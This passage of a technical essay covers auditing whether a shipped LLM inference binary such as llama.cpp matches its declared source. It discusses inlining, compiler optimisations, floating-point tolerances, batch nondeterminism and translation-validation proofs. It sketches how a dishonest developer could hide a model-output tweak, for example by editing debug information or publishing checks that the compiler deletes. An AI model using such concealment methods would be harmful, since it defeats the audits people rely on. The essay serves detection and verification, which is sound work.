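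The 2026 study looked for natural stopping points, meaning functions that no compiler in the test ever inlined into another. These made up 42.7% of the binary functions that it could trace to source. It divided each binary into regions at these points and scored pairs of regions by how far their sets of source functions, *A* and *B*, overlapped:

```
overlap = 2 × (functions in both A and B) / (functions in A + functions in B)
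```

The O0 and O2 versions of `apply_temperature` score 2 × 1 / (1 + 2), or 0.67, when compared alone. Adding `scale` to the O0 region raises the score to 1. Of about 504,000 regions, 71.8% had a perfect counterpart in the other binary and 90.0% scored at least 0.8, far better than single functions did. But the researchers took the stopping points from debug information and ignored source functions that were missing from one of the binaries. In a stripped binary, N2NMatcher has to predict the stopping points with a neural network.

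Auditors can use the same idea when they run code instead of comparing its structure. If the compiler has inlined `apply_temperature` into `sample_token`, they can test `sample_token` in the shipped binary against `sample_token` in the declared source, and the inlining won't affect the comparison. The functions that a dynamic library offers to other programs are good ones to test, since they keep their names and entry points. However, larger units take more complicated inputs. `sample_token` probably picks tokens at random, so the auditor would have to fix the random numbers. Even then, a small change to one score might not change the token chosen, so comparing the list of probabilities just before the choice would be more sensitive.

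### Letting the same compiler decide

Predicting which calls were inlined is mainly useful to people who can't compile the source or don't know which compiler the developer used. An auditor with the declared source and build instructions can rebuild the program and see what the compiler inlined. Even if the rebuilt program doesn't match the shipped one byte for byte, the inlining should be similar. Clang's `-Rpass=inline` reports the calls it inlined, and GCC's `-fdump-ipa-inline` gives similar information. Debug information in the rebuilt copy marks where most of the inlined code ended up.

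The compiler version doesn't have to match exactly. In the O2NMatcher study, two versions of GCC made the same inlining decision for 87% of the calls compared, and about 95% of the calls that a compiler inlined at one optimization level were also inlined at higher levels. GCC's and Clang's decisions had little in common, so a rebuild with the wrong one is a poor guide to what was inlined in the shipped software. A developer can also give the compiler a profile, which records which code ran most often in trial runs. In LLVM, a profile can raise the inlining threshold to 3,000 for a frequent call or lower it to 45 for a rare one, so the profile belongs with the build instructions.

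A real change to the source can also change the inlining around it. The extra line makes `apply_temperature` slightly larger, which could stop the compiler from inlining it into a caller where it would have inlined the declared version. GCC also limits total growth from inlining, so the added code could affect calls elsewhere in the program. The auditor might then see differences in several functions although somebody edited only one. The auditor can narrow them down by marking functions `noinline` or `always_inline` in the rebuilt copy until its function boundaries resemble those in the shipped binary. This shouldn't change what correct code computes, and any remaining differences should be examined more closely.

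### Debug information and audit builds

The developer can make this much easier by releasing the debug information for the shipped binary. Developers often keep it in a separate file after stripping the program, so they may be able to supply it without recompiling. With it, the auditor could see that one instruction in `sample_token` came from `scale` and the next from `apply_temperature`.

The record can be incomplete. Abusabha and colleagues found no entries for inlined functions whose bodies were entirely removed by later optimisation, or for some of the compiler's built-in functions. The developer also controls the record, and a dishonest one could edit it so that the instructions that add 0.5 appear to come from the division in `scale`. The auditor should therefore check that the source line listed for an instruction could have produced it. The false entry would fail that check because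 no line in the declared source adds 0.5.

The developer could also offer a build with inlining turned off. This restores most function boundaries, but not all, because the usual option, `-fno-inline`, doesn't override `always_inline`. The 2024 study, which compiled 51 projects with that option, still had to remove some functions with inlining from its results.

The larger problem is that an audit build is a different file from the shipped binary. A developer who had added the extra line could leave it out of the audit build, and every function would then match the declared source. Even an audit build made in good faith can behave differently from the shipped binary, because some programming errors have visible effects only after optimisation. Unless the developer is withholding a compiler or library that the build needs, the auditor could get much the same result by compiling the declared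 source with the same option. The auditor would still have to compare the audit build with the shipped binary, and would face the same inlining differences that the audit build was meant to avoid. It is better to ask for the debug information from the original build, because it describes the shipped instructions and the auditor can check it against them.

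## How other optimisations and floating-point arithmetic blur the comparison

Inlining moves code from one function to another. Other optimisations rewrite the code inside a function, so the auditor may find the right function and still not recognise it. Some compiler settings also change the numbers the function computes, though usually only in the last digit.

### The loop at O3

At O2, the decompiled `apply_temperature` still tested the temperature once for every score. The temperature doesn't change during the loop, so every test has the same result. At O3, GCC can move the test out of the loop and make two copies of the loop, one for each result, which is called loop unswitching. The GCC manual's chapter *Options That Control Optimization* lists loop unswitching under O3 but not O2.

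The copy for temperatures of 0 and below would only write each score back where it came from, so the compiler can delete it. The other copy divides every score by *t*. Ordinary Intel and AMD processors can divide four single-precision numbers with one instruction, and the compiler's use of such instructions is known as vectorisation. In simplified notation, the altered function might become:

```
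if n <= 0: return
if t > 0:
    i = 0
    while i + 4 <= n:
        scores[i .. i+3] = scores[i .. i+3] / (t, t, t, t)
        i = i + 4
    while i < n:
        scores[i] = scores[i] / t
        i = i + 1
if n > 31000:
    scores[31000] = scores[31000] + 0.5
```

The second loop handles any scores left over after the first loop has processed the rest in groups of four. It never runs with 32,000 scores, and it runs once with 32,001. An auditor who tests only lengths divisible by four would miss any change somebody made to the second loop in the machine code, so the test lengths should include ones that leave remainders of 0, 1, 2 and 3 when divided by four.

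The compiler may also unroll a loop, repeating its body so that each pass does more work. GCC doesn't do this to ordinary loops at O3 unless the developer adds `-funroll-loops` or supplies a profile. Clang often does it without an extra flag. The main loop might then handle 16 scores in each pass, with up to 15 left over.

GCC's manual describes many other rewrites that change how a function looks:

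| In the declared source | What GCC may produce | From level |
|---|---|---|
| a short `if` | arithmetic with no jump | O1 |
| a loop that fills memory with zeros | a call to the library function `memset` | O2 |
| a `switch` that sets a variable | a table of values | O2 |
| a loop that computes a checksum | a table or a special processor instruction | O2 |
| one loop that does two jobs | two loops | O3 |
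| a loop over rows, then columns | a loop over columns, then rows | O3 |

These optimisations should not change what a correct program computes, but they make a line-by-line comparison of the decompiled code with the source unreliable. A rebuild of the source with the developer's compiler and flags should contain the same optimisations.

### Checks that the compiler deletes

A compiler can leave out work that has no effect on the program's results. At optimisation level O1 and above, GCC removes instructions whose results are never used. It also removes memory writes that are overwritten before anything reads them. Suppose a server's source overwrites each user's prompt with zeros before releasing the memory. Nothing in the program reads those zeros, so an optimising compiler may remove the overwrite and leave the prompt in memory. The source then contains a privacy measure that the binary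 lacks, even though the developer compiled exactly what they published.

Checks can disappear because of undefined behaviour. The C standard doesn't define the result of certain operations, such as adding two signed integers whose sum is too large to store, and compilers assume that correct programs never perform them. Consider a function that receives two signed integers, a starting position and a length:

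```c
if (count < 0) return -1;
if (start + count < start) return -1;
```

The programmer wrote the second line to catch sums that are too large. At O0, with a start of 2,147,483,647 and a count of 1, the sum wraps round to −2,147,483,648 and the function returns −1. An optimising compiler assumes that the sum fits. If so, the second test can never succeed, because the first line ensures that `count` isn't negative, and the compiler deletes the test. Similarly, if a program uses a pointer and only afterwards checks whether it is null (an address that points to nothing), GCC can drop the check.

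An auditor who tests the shipped binary against an O0 build of the source will see different results on such an input. Strictly, this isn't a divergence, because C doesn't define the program's behaviour on that input, so the input isn't valid. If the auditor rebuilds with the developer's flags, the compiler should remove the check from that copy too. Adding `-fwrapv`, which makes signed arithmetic wrap around on overflow, and `-fno-delete-null-pointer-checks` should restore both the overflow checks and the null-pointer checks.

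The auditor should still report the missing check, since anyone who can send the server that input can exploit it. A dishonest developer could publish such a check knowing that the compiler will remove it. Readers of the source would see the check, and a rebuild would match the shipped file byte for byte.

### What optimisation costs in recovered code

Kohli and colleagues measured how these changes affect LLM decompilers. They chose 500 C functions of varying difficulty from ExeBench and compiled each for nine processor architectures at five optimisation levels, with and without symbols, which gives 45,000 samples. The fifth level, Os, optimises for size. This table gives re-executability, as a percentage, for the five methods that rewrite a classical decompiler's output:

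| Method | O0 | O1 | O2 | O3 | Os |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent4Decompile | 64 | 59 | 56 | 54 | 58 |
| FidelityGPT | 42 | 36 | 32 | 32 | 33 |
| SK2Decompile | 42 | 33 | 30 | 30 | 32 |
| LLM4Decompile | 32 | 26 | 24 | 25 | 24 |
| DeGPT | 30 | 26 | 23 | 22 | 25 |

Most of the decline occurs between O0 and O2. The averages include results for small embedded processors, on which every method in the table did worse. Across all optimisation levels, Agent4Decompile passed on 64% of samples for 64-bit Intel and AMD processors but 40% for one type of ARM microcontroller.

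A function can fail because its code won't compile with the program that calls it, or because it compiles but gives wrong results. The study's figures allow a rough estimate of each. Between O0 and O3, Agent4Decompile's pass rate fell by ten percentage points, and about nine of those points came from functions that no longer compiled with their callers. SK2Decompile's pass rate fell by twelve points, about half of them from functions that gave wrong results. Most of Agent4Decompile's added failures are therefore ones an auditor can see, although tests of this kind missed the errors in `decode6` and may have missed some here.

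Kohli and colleagues scored readability separately, as the improvement over Ghidra's output on an index of 31 code features. At O3, FidelityGPT improved readability by 0.39 and Agent4Decompile by only 0.02, although Agent4Decompile's code passed its tests far more often. In another trial, giving a model one round of compiler error messages raised re-executability by about a quarter but cut the readability gain by 18%, partly because the model added defensive code to make the function compile. An auditor could mistake this added code for undeclared code in the binary.

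Removing symbols hurt decompilation much less than optimisation did. For the four best methods, re-executability changed by at most two points. LLM4Decompile's re-executability fell from 29% to 23%, and its readability gain fell from 0.19 to 0.01. A stripped binary is therefore harder to read, but a good decompiler recovers its behaviour about as often as when the symbols are present.

One score, the share of recovered functions that compiled back to the original machine code, was higher for optimised builds. The researchers recompiled each function with the original compiler and flags, then compared the machine code, ignoring addresses that the linker fills in. Agent4Decompile matched 10% of functions at O0, 28% at O1 and 25% at O3. This is probably because an O0 build gives every variable its own place in memory, so one extra variable changes the bytes, whereas an optimising compiler removes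 such differences. Byte comparison of recompiled functions is therefore more useful to an auditor on release builds than on O0 builds.

As in DeBench, C++ was much harder to recover than C. Kohli and colleagues had a model translate 50 of the C functions into C++ and other languages, then tried to recover them from binaries. With one round of compiler feedback, all the recovered C++ compiled, but only 12% passed its tests. Most of the failures occurred because the functions had the wrong parameters or return types, so the test harness couldn't call them. Asking for C instead raised the pass rate to 27%.

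### Why the last digit can change

A single-precision number has 24 significant binary digits, or about seven decimal ones, and the processor rounds the result of each operation to fit. The order of operations can therefore affect the result. Adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216, because single precision can't represent 16,777,217. Adding 1 a second time has no effect either, but adding the two 1s together first and then adding the large number gives 16,777,218.

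Division offers another example. Suppose a score is 5 and the temperature is 3. `apply_temperature` divides every score by the same temperature, so it would be faster to compute 1/3 once and multiply each score by it. In 32-bit arithmetic, the two methods give:

```
5 / 3            = 1.66666667  which rounds to  1.66666663
1 / 3            = 0.33333333  which rounds to  0.333333343
5 × 0.333333343  = 1.66666672  which rounds to  1.66666675
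```

The two answers are adjacent single-precision numbers. The second involves two roundings instead of one. GCC doesn't make this substitution at O3 unless the developer permits it with a flag, because the first answer is the expected one under the C standard.

| GCC flag | What it permits | Included in plain O3? |
|---|---|---|
| `-freciprocal-math` | multiplying by 1/*t* instead of dividing by *t* | no |
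| `-fassociative-math` | regrouping a sum | no |
| `-ffinite-math-only` | assuming that no value is infinite or NaN | no |
| `-ffp-contract=fast` | rounding once, not twice, in *a* × *b* + *c* | on by default for C++, and for C unless the developer asks for strict standard C |

The option `-ffast-math` turns on the first three, and `-funsafe-math-optimizations` turns on the first two. llama.cpp uses fast arithmetic in its CUDA builds and has added `-funsafe-math-optimizations` to its builds for AMD GPUs.

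Regrouping matters most for sums. To turn scores into probabilities, an inference program adds up *e*^*s* over the whole vocabulary. A vectorised version might keep four running totals and combine them at the end, which changes the order of the additions. According to LLVM's documentation, on most targets its compilers vectorise such a sum only if the developer has allowed regrouping. On 64-bit ARM and RISC-V, LLVM can use vector instructions that keep the original order, but they are usually slower. The division in `apply_temperature` doesn't have this problem, because it handles each score separately.

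The optimisation in the last row of the table is easy to overlook because the developer doesn't have to request it. If the processor has an instruction that multiplies and adds with a single rounding, GCC will use it in most C++ code. Two people can therefore compile llama.cpp at the same optimisation level and get different numerical results because only one of them allowed these instructions.

A compiler that assumes values are finite can change more than a digit of the result. For example, it can reverse the test in `scale`, which gives a different result for a NaN temperature. llama.cpp's *ggml : prevent builds with -ffinite-math-only* blocks builds that use this flag. Its developers had seen results vary when the server handled several requests at once, and traced the problem to the flag. They suspected that a function that should turn very small values into 0 was returning NaN or other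 garbage. The forum thread *Fast math SPEC 2017 FP failure for povray* reports that a graphics benchmark compiled with fast arithmetic stopped with an error about its viewing angle. It ran once the user switched off the finite-values assumption.

### Choosing a tolerance

Since honest builds can differ in the last digit, a test that requires identical digits will raise false alarms. A sensible tolerance depends on the function. For numbers in the normal range, one rounding changes a result by at most 2^−24 of its value, or about 0.00000006. Dividing by *t* takes one rounding and multiplying by 1/*t* takes two, so the two versions of `apply_temperature` should agree to within about three times that fraction. For a score of 20, they should differ by less than 0.000004. The extra 0.5 in the altered version is more than 100,000 times as large.

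Sums need a wider tolerance. When a program adds 32,000 positive numbers in single precision, the worst-case error is about 32,000 roundings, or 0.2% of the total. The usual error is far smaller, because roundings up and down mostly cancel. If an auditor applied a 0.2% tolerance to every function, a developer could alter the temperature by 0.1% unnoticed, and Vu and Tan's kernel with the wrong sign shows that such errors do fall within tolerances. A better method is to compile the declared source several ways, measure how much each function's results vary, and set its tolerance slightly above that variation.

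The auditor should also compare a GPU kernel with a GPU build of the declared source, if one is available, rather than with a CPU build. *LLM4FP* (2025) used a language model to write programs that expose numerical differences between compilers. Results sometimes differed between two CPU compilers, but they differed more often between a CPU compiler and a GPU compiler, and not only at aggressive optimisation settings. The choice of GPU compiler may also matter. *Testing GPU Numerics* (2024) cautions that O2 in NVIDIA's compiler may not perform the same optimisations as O2 in AMD's, and that their fast-math options may differ too.

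### One server, several answers

A single binary can also produce different outputs from the same input. Language-model servers often give different answers to the same prompt, even at a temperature of 0, where the server always picks the highest-scoring token. Willison (2025) quotes an analysis by the AI company Thinking Machines that attributes this mainly to changes in the number of requests a server handles at once, which affect CPU servers too. The company rejects the common explanation that GPU threads finish in an unpredictable order, because a typical pass through a model doesn't contain the operations that would make thread order matter.

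A busy server groups requests into batches. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) explains that GPU libraries choose how to do a calculation partly by the size of the batch. When the batch is small, a matrix routine may split each long sum among several groups of threads to keep the GPU busy, then add the partial sums. It may not split the sums when the batch is larger. The GPU then adds the same numbers for a given prompt in a different order, which slightly changes the model's scores.

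Usually this doesn't affect the chosen token. But if two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny change can reverse their order, and every later token depends on that choice. Gond and colleagues ran 350 requests through Llama-3.1-8B one at a time, then again on a server receiving six requests a second. In the requests they plotted, hundreds of tokens typically matched before the first difference, but the two texts had almost nothing in common after it.

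LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports 50 trials of SGLang, an open serving engine, using prompts cut from one long text. The same prompt produced up to 18 different outputs. A difference in output between a developer's service and a rebuilt copy is therefore very weak evidence of tampering.

### What batch-invariant kernels restore

Thinking Machines addressed this by writing batch-invariant kernels, which add the numbers for each request in the same order whatever else is in the batch. SGLang and vLLM have both adopted them. In LMSYS's tests of SGLang's deterministic mode, each prompt gave the same output every time. SGLang also replaced the usual random choice of token with one that depends only on the scores and a seed supplied with the request, so answers are repeatable at temperatures above 0.

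Batch-invariant kernels are slower because they can't adapt to batch size. LMSYS measured an average slowdown of 34% for its two faster versions, against 61.5% for Thinking Machines' original code. Gond and colleagues found that the original matrix kernel ran 63% slower than NVIDIA's cuBLAS at peak speed. In their server test, 11 ordinary requests together produced 931 tokens a second. When one of the 11 required deterministic output, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels and the rate fell to 415.

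Two newer designs try to avoid this overhead. LLM-42, by Gond and colleagues, generates tokens with ordinary fast kernels, then recomputes them in groups of fixed size and rolls back if a token differs. More than half of requests needed no correction, and only those that ask for deterministic output incur the overhead of checking. *CoRun* (2026) pads each batch to a fixed size, because most fast kernels give a request the same result anywhere in a batch as long as the batch size doesn't change.

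An auditor with a copy of the program can use this property without special kernels by sending both versions one request at a time. The auditor should also switch off the cache that reuses work from earlier prompts, because it can change how the server divides the calculation. The two versions should then give identical scores if they run on the same type of GPU with the same libraries and build flags.

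Repeatable output makes small changes much easier to detect. When the extra 0.5 raises the chance of token 31,000 from 1% to about 1.6%, two versions that use SGLang's method with the same seed will choose different tokens in about 0.6% of cases, and each mismatch needs an explanation. On an ordinary server, these mismatches would be hard to distinguish from the differences that batching causes. Comparing the scores directly works even better because the extra 0.5 appears every time.

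Deterministic mode replaces some of the kernels that the service normally uses. Identical output in that mode provides no evidence about the replaced kernels, so the auditor has to test them separately, at a fixed batch size.

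## Proving that machine code follows its source

Even `scale` has 2^64 possible inputs, too many to test. A proof can cover them all because it treats *x* and *t* as unknowns instead of particular numbers.

No method can prove or disprove equivalence for every pair of programs. For any program *P*, we can write one function that returns 0 immediately and another that runs *P* and then returns 0. The two functions are equivalent exactly when *P* finishes, so a perfect equivalence checker could determine whether any program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that. Real computers have limited memory, so in principle a checker could follow a program through every state it can reach, but a single kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 possible states, which is too many to check.

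Turing's result allows for a checker that sometimes fails to reach an answer, and many practical pairs of programs are much easier to compare than the worst case. Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels*, make this point about GPU code, which tends to follow regular patterns. A source function and its compiled version are also easier to compare, because a compiler usually keeps the overall order of the work and changes it in a limited number of known ways.

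### Checking a single compilation

One way to guarantee that binaries follow their source is to prove a compiler correct once, for every program it accepts, as was done for the C compiler CompCert. But an auditor can't choose the developer's compiler, and few developers use CompCert. Translation validation, which Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman proposed in 1998, instead checks the result of a single compilation, so it can work with an ordinary compiler such as GCC.

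The usual goal is to prove refinement, which means that on every input for which the source has defined behaviour, the binary does something the source allows. When the source's behaviour is undefined, as when a signed sum overflows, the binary may do anything. For a function like `scale`, which has one correct result for each valid input, refinement is the same as semantic equivalence.

The validator first translates both versions into logical formulas. For `scale`, where `div` stands for single-precision division, they are roughly:

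```
source:    r1 = if t > 0 then div(x, t) else x
binary:    r2 = if not (t > 0) then x else div(x, t)
question:  is there any x and t for which r1 and r2 differ?
```

An SMT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of formulas, then looks for such an *x* and *t*. If it proves that none exist, the two versions agree on every input. The solver needs only one fact about division here, that dividing the same two numbers twice gives the same result.

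The loop in `apply_temperature` needs another step, because *n* can be large and the solver can't follow every pass separately. The validator pairs the top of the source loop with the top of the binary loop and proves by induction that the two stay in step:

1. On the first visit to the top of the loop, both versions have the same counter, the same temperature and the same scores in memory.
2. If this is true on one visit, then after one more pass it is still true, or both versions have left the loop.

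For the altered binary, both steps succeed, but the proof fails after the loop. The source returns at that point, while the binary first compares *n* with 31,000. The solver would produce a counterexample, such as a list of 31,001 scores, and the auditor could run both versions on it to confirm that they behave differently. Unlike random tests, the solver uses the comparison in the machine code to find this case.

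### The seL4 kernel

The best-known example of this method on a real binary is seL4, a small operating-system kernel. Researchers had already proved that its C code follows a formal specification, but the proof did not cover the compiled file. In *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel* (2013), Sewell, Myreen and Klein extended the proof to the machine code that an unmodified copy of GCC 4.5.1 generated for ARM processors. GCC compiled the kernel's roughly 9,500 lines of C into 11,736 instructions at optimization level O1.

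They used a decompiler that proves its own output correct. One of their examples is a C function that returns `(i + j) / 2` for two unsigned integers. GCC compiles it to three instructions, which add the numbers, shift the sum right by one bit and return. From these the decompiler extracts a mathematical function:

```
avg(r0, r1) = (r1 + r0) >> 1      using 32-bit arithmetic
```

The decompiler also produces a theorem stating that if the processor starts at the first instruction with the two numbers in registers 0 and 1, it will reach the return address with `avg(r0, r1)` in register 0. To derive this, the decompiler takes the effect of each instruction from a formal model of the ARM processor, then combines these effects along each path through the code, turning loops into recursive functions. The theorem makes this output much stronger evidence than Ghidra's, though the theorem depends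 on the processor model, which its developers had tested against real chips.

Local variables caused some difficulty because the formal model of C treats them as separate from memory, while compiled code often keeps them on the stack, where reading one looks like any other memory access. Sewell and colleagues modified the decompiler to recognise stack accesses and turn them back into variables. This worked because seL4's C code never takes the address of a local variable, which the C model already forbade.

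The validator then converted the C and the extracted functions into the same simple graph language and compared them one function at a time, with these results:

| | O1 | O2 |
|---|---|---|
| Machine instructions | 11,736 | 12,299 |
| Pairs of functions | 260 | 225 |
| Proved | 234 | 145 |
| Failed | 0 | 18 |
| Abandoned | 26 | 62 |
| Time for the proofs | 59 minutes | 4 hours 23 minutes |

Decompilation took another six to eight hours. None of the 18 failures at O2 revealed a compiler bug. In most, the validator couldn't find matching points in the two loops, usually because GCC had unrolled or restructured one.

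The proof leaves out seL4's assembly routines and the operations that control hardware directly. Inlining accounted for most of the functions abandoned at O2. At O1, 21 of the 26 abandoned functions were hardware operations, and only two others had absorbed one through inlining. At O2, 47 functions had absorbed one. The kernel ran 15% to 20% slower when compiled at O1 than at O2, depending on the operation measured.

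To account for ordinary C functions that the compiler had inlined, the validator looked for functions that the C code called but whose names were missing from the binary, and copied their bodies into their callers. If the binary contained a function with no counterpart in C, the validator copied that one into its caller too. Sewell and colleagues warn that this rule can fail if the compiler inlines a function in some places but not others. The rule also depends on function names, which an auditor with a stripped binary would first have to recover using a rebuilt copy.

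For a loop with a small fixed number of passes, the validator proved the limit and treated each pass as separate code. For other loops, it searched for a pair of matching points and a relation between the variables there, then used induction. The first plausible relation worked for 33 of 43 loops. The other ten took an average of 15 attempts, and one of them took 84. The method couldn't handle nested loops, which excluded three functions at O1. This is a serious restriction for AI software because matrix multiplication is normally written as three nested loops.

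The researchers also had to edit the source, changing some type definitions to remove unused bytes from data structures and adjusting two functions that their tools couldn't handle. An auditor who edited the source would be proving something about a different program from the one the developer declared.

The validator also assumes that the C code has no undefined behaviour, meaning that it never overflows a signed integer, uses an invalid pointer or breaks certain other rules. This was reasonable for seL4 because the earlier proof, at more than 200,000 lines, had established nearly all of it. No inference engine appears to have such a proof. Without one, an auditor could show only that the binary follows the source on inputs that trigger no undefined behaviour, and would have to find out separately which inputs those are.

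### Maintaining the seL4 proof

*Formal Replay of Translation Validation for Highly Optimised C* (2014) aimed to repeat the solvers' reasoning inside Isabelle/HOL, the proof assistant that checks the rest of the seL4 proof, so that nobody would have to rely on complicated solver code. Sewell's doctoral thesis, *Translation validation for verified, efficient and timely operating systems* (2017), adapted the method to address timing as well as correctness. Others have since built a version for 64-bit RISC-V processors, according to Trustworthy Systems' *Proving compilation correctness*.

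Keeping the tools working has been difficult. *A Deep Dive into seL4's Binary Verification Story* (Spinale, 2025) lists changes to seL4 and GCC that the tools did not yet handle. The tools were being rewritten in September 2025. The new proof checker was complete, but the part that searches for loop relations was not. Support for the O2 optimization level and 64-bit ARM was still a goal twelve years after the original paper. Because llama.cpp changes far more often than a verified kernel, its auditor would need tools that tolerate new code and new compiler versions.

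### Validators for other compilers

*Foundational Refinement Proofs for EVM Bytecode, at the Price of Tokens* (Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou, 2026) summarises two other projects that compared C with compiled code for more ordinary programs. In 2004 Rival validated three embedded programs of up to 74,000 lines of C, compiled at low optimisation, in under ten seconds each. The validator matched points in the source to points in the compiled code using the compiler's debug information, which was partly wrong for optimised code and needed repair by hand.

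Dynamo, a 2024 tool, compares Intel and AMD machine code from GCC, Clang or Intel's compiler with Clang's unoptimised intermediate code for the same C function. It uses no hints from the compiler. On 72 functions from the compression program bzip2, each with fewer than 190 instructions, it validated 64 at optimisation level O1 and 54 at O2. This took about six hours of processor time. Dynamo is the closest of these tools to what an auditor of llama.cpp's CPU build would need, but its success rate fell at O2, and the release build uses the higher level O3.

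Alive2, the most widely used validator for LLVM, compares a function in LLVM's intermediate language before and after an optimisation. It can catch bugs in the optimiser but doesn't examine the machine code. A successor called arm-tv compares LLVM's intermediate code with the 64-bit ARM code generated from it, and its developers have used it to find dozens of bugs in LLVM's code generator. Both tools mainly serve compiler developers, who have the intermediate code. An auditor could generate that code from the declared source, but would then have to trust the part of the compiler that produces it.

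Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain in *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* that Alive2 follows a loop only up to a fixed number of passes, so a clean result doesn't rule out differences on later passes. With a limit of 100 passes on `apply_temperature`, such a tool would check only lists of up to about 100 scores and miss the change at 31,000. The solver can also run out of time on simple arithmetic. If *x* and *y* are unsigned 32-bit integers, dividing *x* by *y*, discarding the remainder and multiplying by *y* can never give more than *x*, but Alive2 failed to prove this in two hours.

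### Proofs written by language models

Liao and colleagues proved the same fact in under six minutes with Trivet. Trivet generates an outline of the proof in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant, and completes the routine parts automatically. A language model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then fills in the rest. Lean's small core program checks every step and rejects any mistaken proof, and the model tries again. If the optimisation is wrong, the model has to find a counterexample, which Lean also checks.

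Trivet settled 147 of 148 test cases taken from LLVM or based on real LLVM changes. Of 30 correct changes to loop-free code with fixed number sizes, Trivet proved all 30 and Alive2 proved 20. Fifteen of those changes were chosen because they were hard for tools like Alive2. On the other 15, Alive2 took less than a second each, while Trivet typically took nearly eight minutes. Trivet can also prove some loops correct for any number of passes. It doesn't yet handle memory or floating-point arithmetic, so it couldn't check either function in the running example.

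Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou used AI agents to verify complete compiled programs. Their framework, EquiVM, handles smart contracts, programs that run on the Ethereum blockchain. The agents proved in Lean that the bytecode of 35 real contracts refines a readable specification of what each contract does. For the nine largest, GPT-6 Astra took six to 35 hours per proof, and four of those proofs needed no human input after the first instruction. The researchers completed the whole evaluation within one month, using two $200 subscriptions.

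These proofs survived changes better than seL4's tools did. When the researchers changed an optimiser setting for one contract, an agent repaired its proof in 28 minutes, compared with 18 hours for the original. Switching to a different version of the compiler's internal pipeline required a largely new proof, which took 11 hours. Preparing the specifications also exposed a known compiler bug that random tests had missed in two contracts.

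In EquiVM, a script drafts the specification from the source code, then an agent tests the draft against the bytecode and corrects the draft where the two differ. If the developer had added an undeclared instruction to the bytecode, the agent might copy it into the specification and then correctly prove that the bytecode matches. An auditor must therefore derive the specification from the declared source alone and treat every later correction as a possible divergence.

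### Proving a property instead

A proof about a binary need not involve its source. On October 30, 2026, the security companies Zellic and V12 published a Lean proof about a complete program for 64-bit Intel and AMD processors under Linux. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) believes it is the first published proof to cover such a program from start to finish, including its copy of glibc, the standard C library on most Linux systems. The proof shows that every run that reaches the `main` function ends in a specified way. A run may also crash or get stuck during start-up, but the proof limits what the program can do before then.

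Including glibc made even a simple program difficult to verify. The library's start-up code compares strings with a routine written by hand for AVX-512, a set of vector instructions. That routine has 316 instructions and 45 jumps, while the equivalent in a simpler library for RISC-V has 14 instructions and four jumps. The proof assumes a particular processor model, a single thread and no interference from outside the program, among other conditions. The project, which began only in mid-September, used both AI models and human experts.

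*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) describes a proof about xv6, a teaching operating system with 6,657 lines of C and assembly. The proof shows that if a user types `echo hello world`, the system can print only `hello world` or one of a few permitted errors. It covers eight processor cores running at once, interrupts and power failures. AI agents wrote most of the proof, which took 102 days and about 1.6 million lines for 8,725 machine instructions, or roughly 180 lines per instruction.

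Results like these can be more useful than a match with source code, because the source may be wrong. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found 11 bugs in xv6, and a binary that matched the original source would have had them all. But a property proof doesn't show that the binary matches its source unless the property covers everything the source does. For example, an auditor might prove that `apply_temperature` never writes outside its list of scores. The altered version would pass, since token 31,000 is inside the list. To catch it, the property would have to require each final score to equal the original divided by *t*, or the original if *t* is not above 0, which restates the declared source.

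### What can be wrong with a checked proof

A proof checker can have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean 4.33.1 accepting a very short false proof of a theorem whose real proof is enormous. The bug affected every stable version up to that one, and Lean's developers have since fixed it. A proof written in good faith is unlikely to depend on such a bug, but a developer who supplies a proof with a binary could exploit one deliberately. The auditor should therefore recheck the proof in a current version and, if possible, in a second checker.

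The formal description of the machine can be wrong too. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found an error in the official model of RISC-V. Two of the EquiVM proofs stalled because the model of Ethereum's virtual machine returned no data for memory reads of 264 bytes or more.

A proof about source code also leaves out the software that the program depends on. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzzing a verified version of the compression library zlib and finding a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the support code that every compiled Lean program includes. Proofs about a complete binary, like Zellic's, cover this support code because it is in the file.

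### The distance to an inference engine

llama.cpp has about 43 times as much C and C++ as seL4 had C, but the auditor needs proofs only for the functions that still differ after a rebuild. The nature of the code is a bigger problem.

Most of llama.cpp is C++, but the seL4 tools accept only a restricted form of C. They reject many uses of function pointers, which C++ relies on for inheritance. But engineers at Category Labs have used language models to write proofs about the C++ source of part of a blockchain program, according to Backlist's *AI-assisted formal verification of real C++ in the Monad execution client* (2026). Connecting such a proof to optimised machine code would be a separate task.

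Threads are another obstacle. The seL4 validator and the Zellic proof assume that nothing else changes a function's data while it runs. An inference engine divides its matrix arithmetic among several threads, so the auditor would have to show that the threads don't interfere with each other. The xv6 proof suggests that this is possible but takes considerable work.

Floating-point arithmetic is manageable as long as both versions do the same operations in the same order, as in the `scale` example. If the compiler multiplies by 1/*t* instead of dividing by *t*, the solver has to account for rounding and will report the difference in the last digit. The auditor then has to either prove that this difference stays within a tolerance, which is harder, or ignore rounding. Driscoll and colleagues ignore it by treating floating-point values as exact real numbers.

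llama.cpp's CPU routines include hand-written vector code that uses many intrinsics, C functions that each stand for a particular processor instruction. Compilers usually keep these operations recognisable, which should make the source and machine code easier to match, but the validator needs a formal description of every instruction used. The Zellic proof is some evidence that AVX-512 code can be verified, although it covers string comparison, which requires no floating-point arithmetic.

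The auditor can avoid several of these problems by proving the shipped function equivalent to the same function in the rebuilt copy, instead of to the source text. Both are machine code from the same compiler, so the auditor needs no formal model of C++, most loops should have the same structure, and the floating-point operations should mostly be identical. The auditor has to trust the compiler, as with an exact rebuild. Nobody appears to have published such a proof for an inference engine, but current solvers should easily handle a function as small as `apply_temperature`.

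## Recovering a neural network from a compiled model

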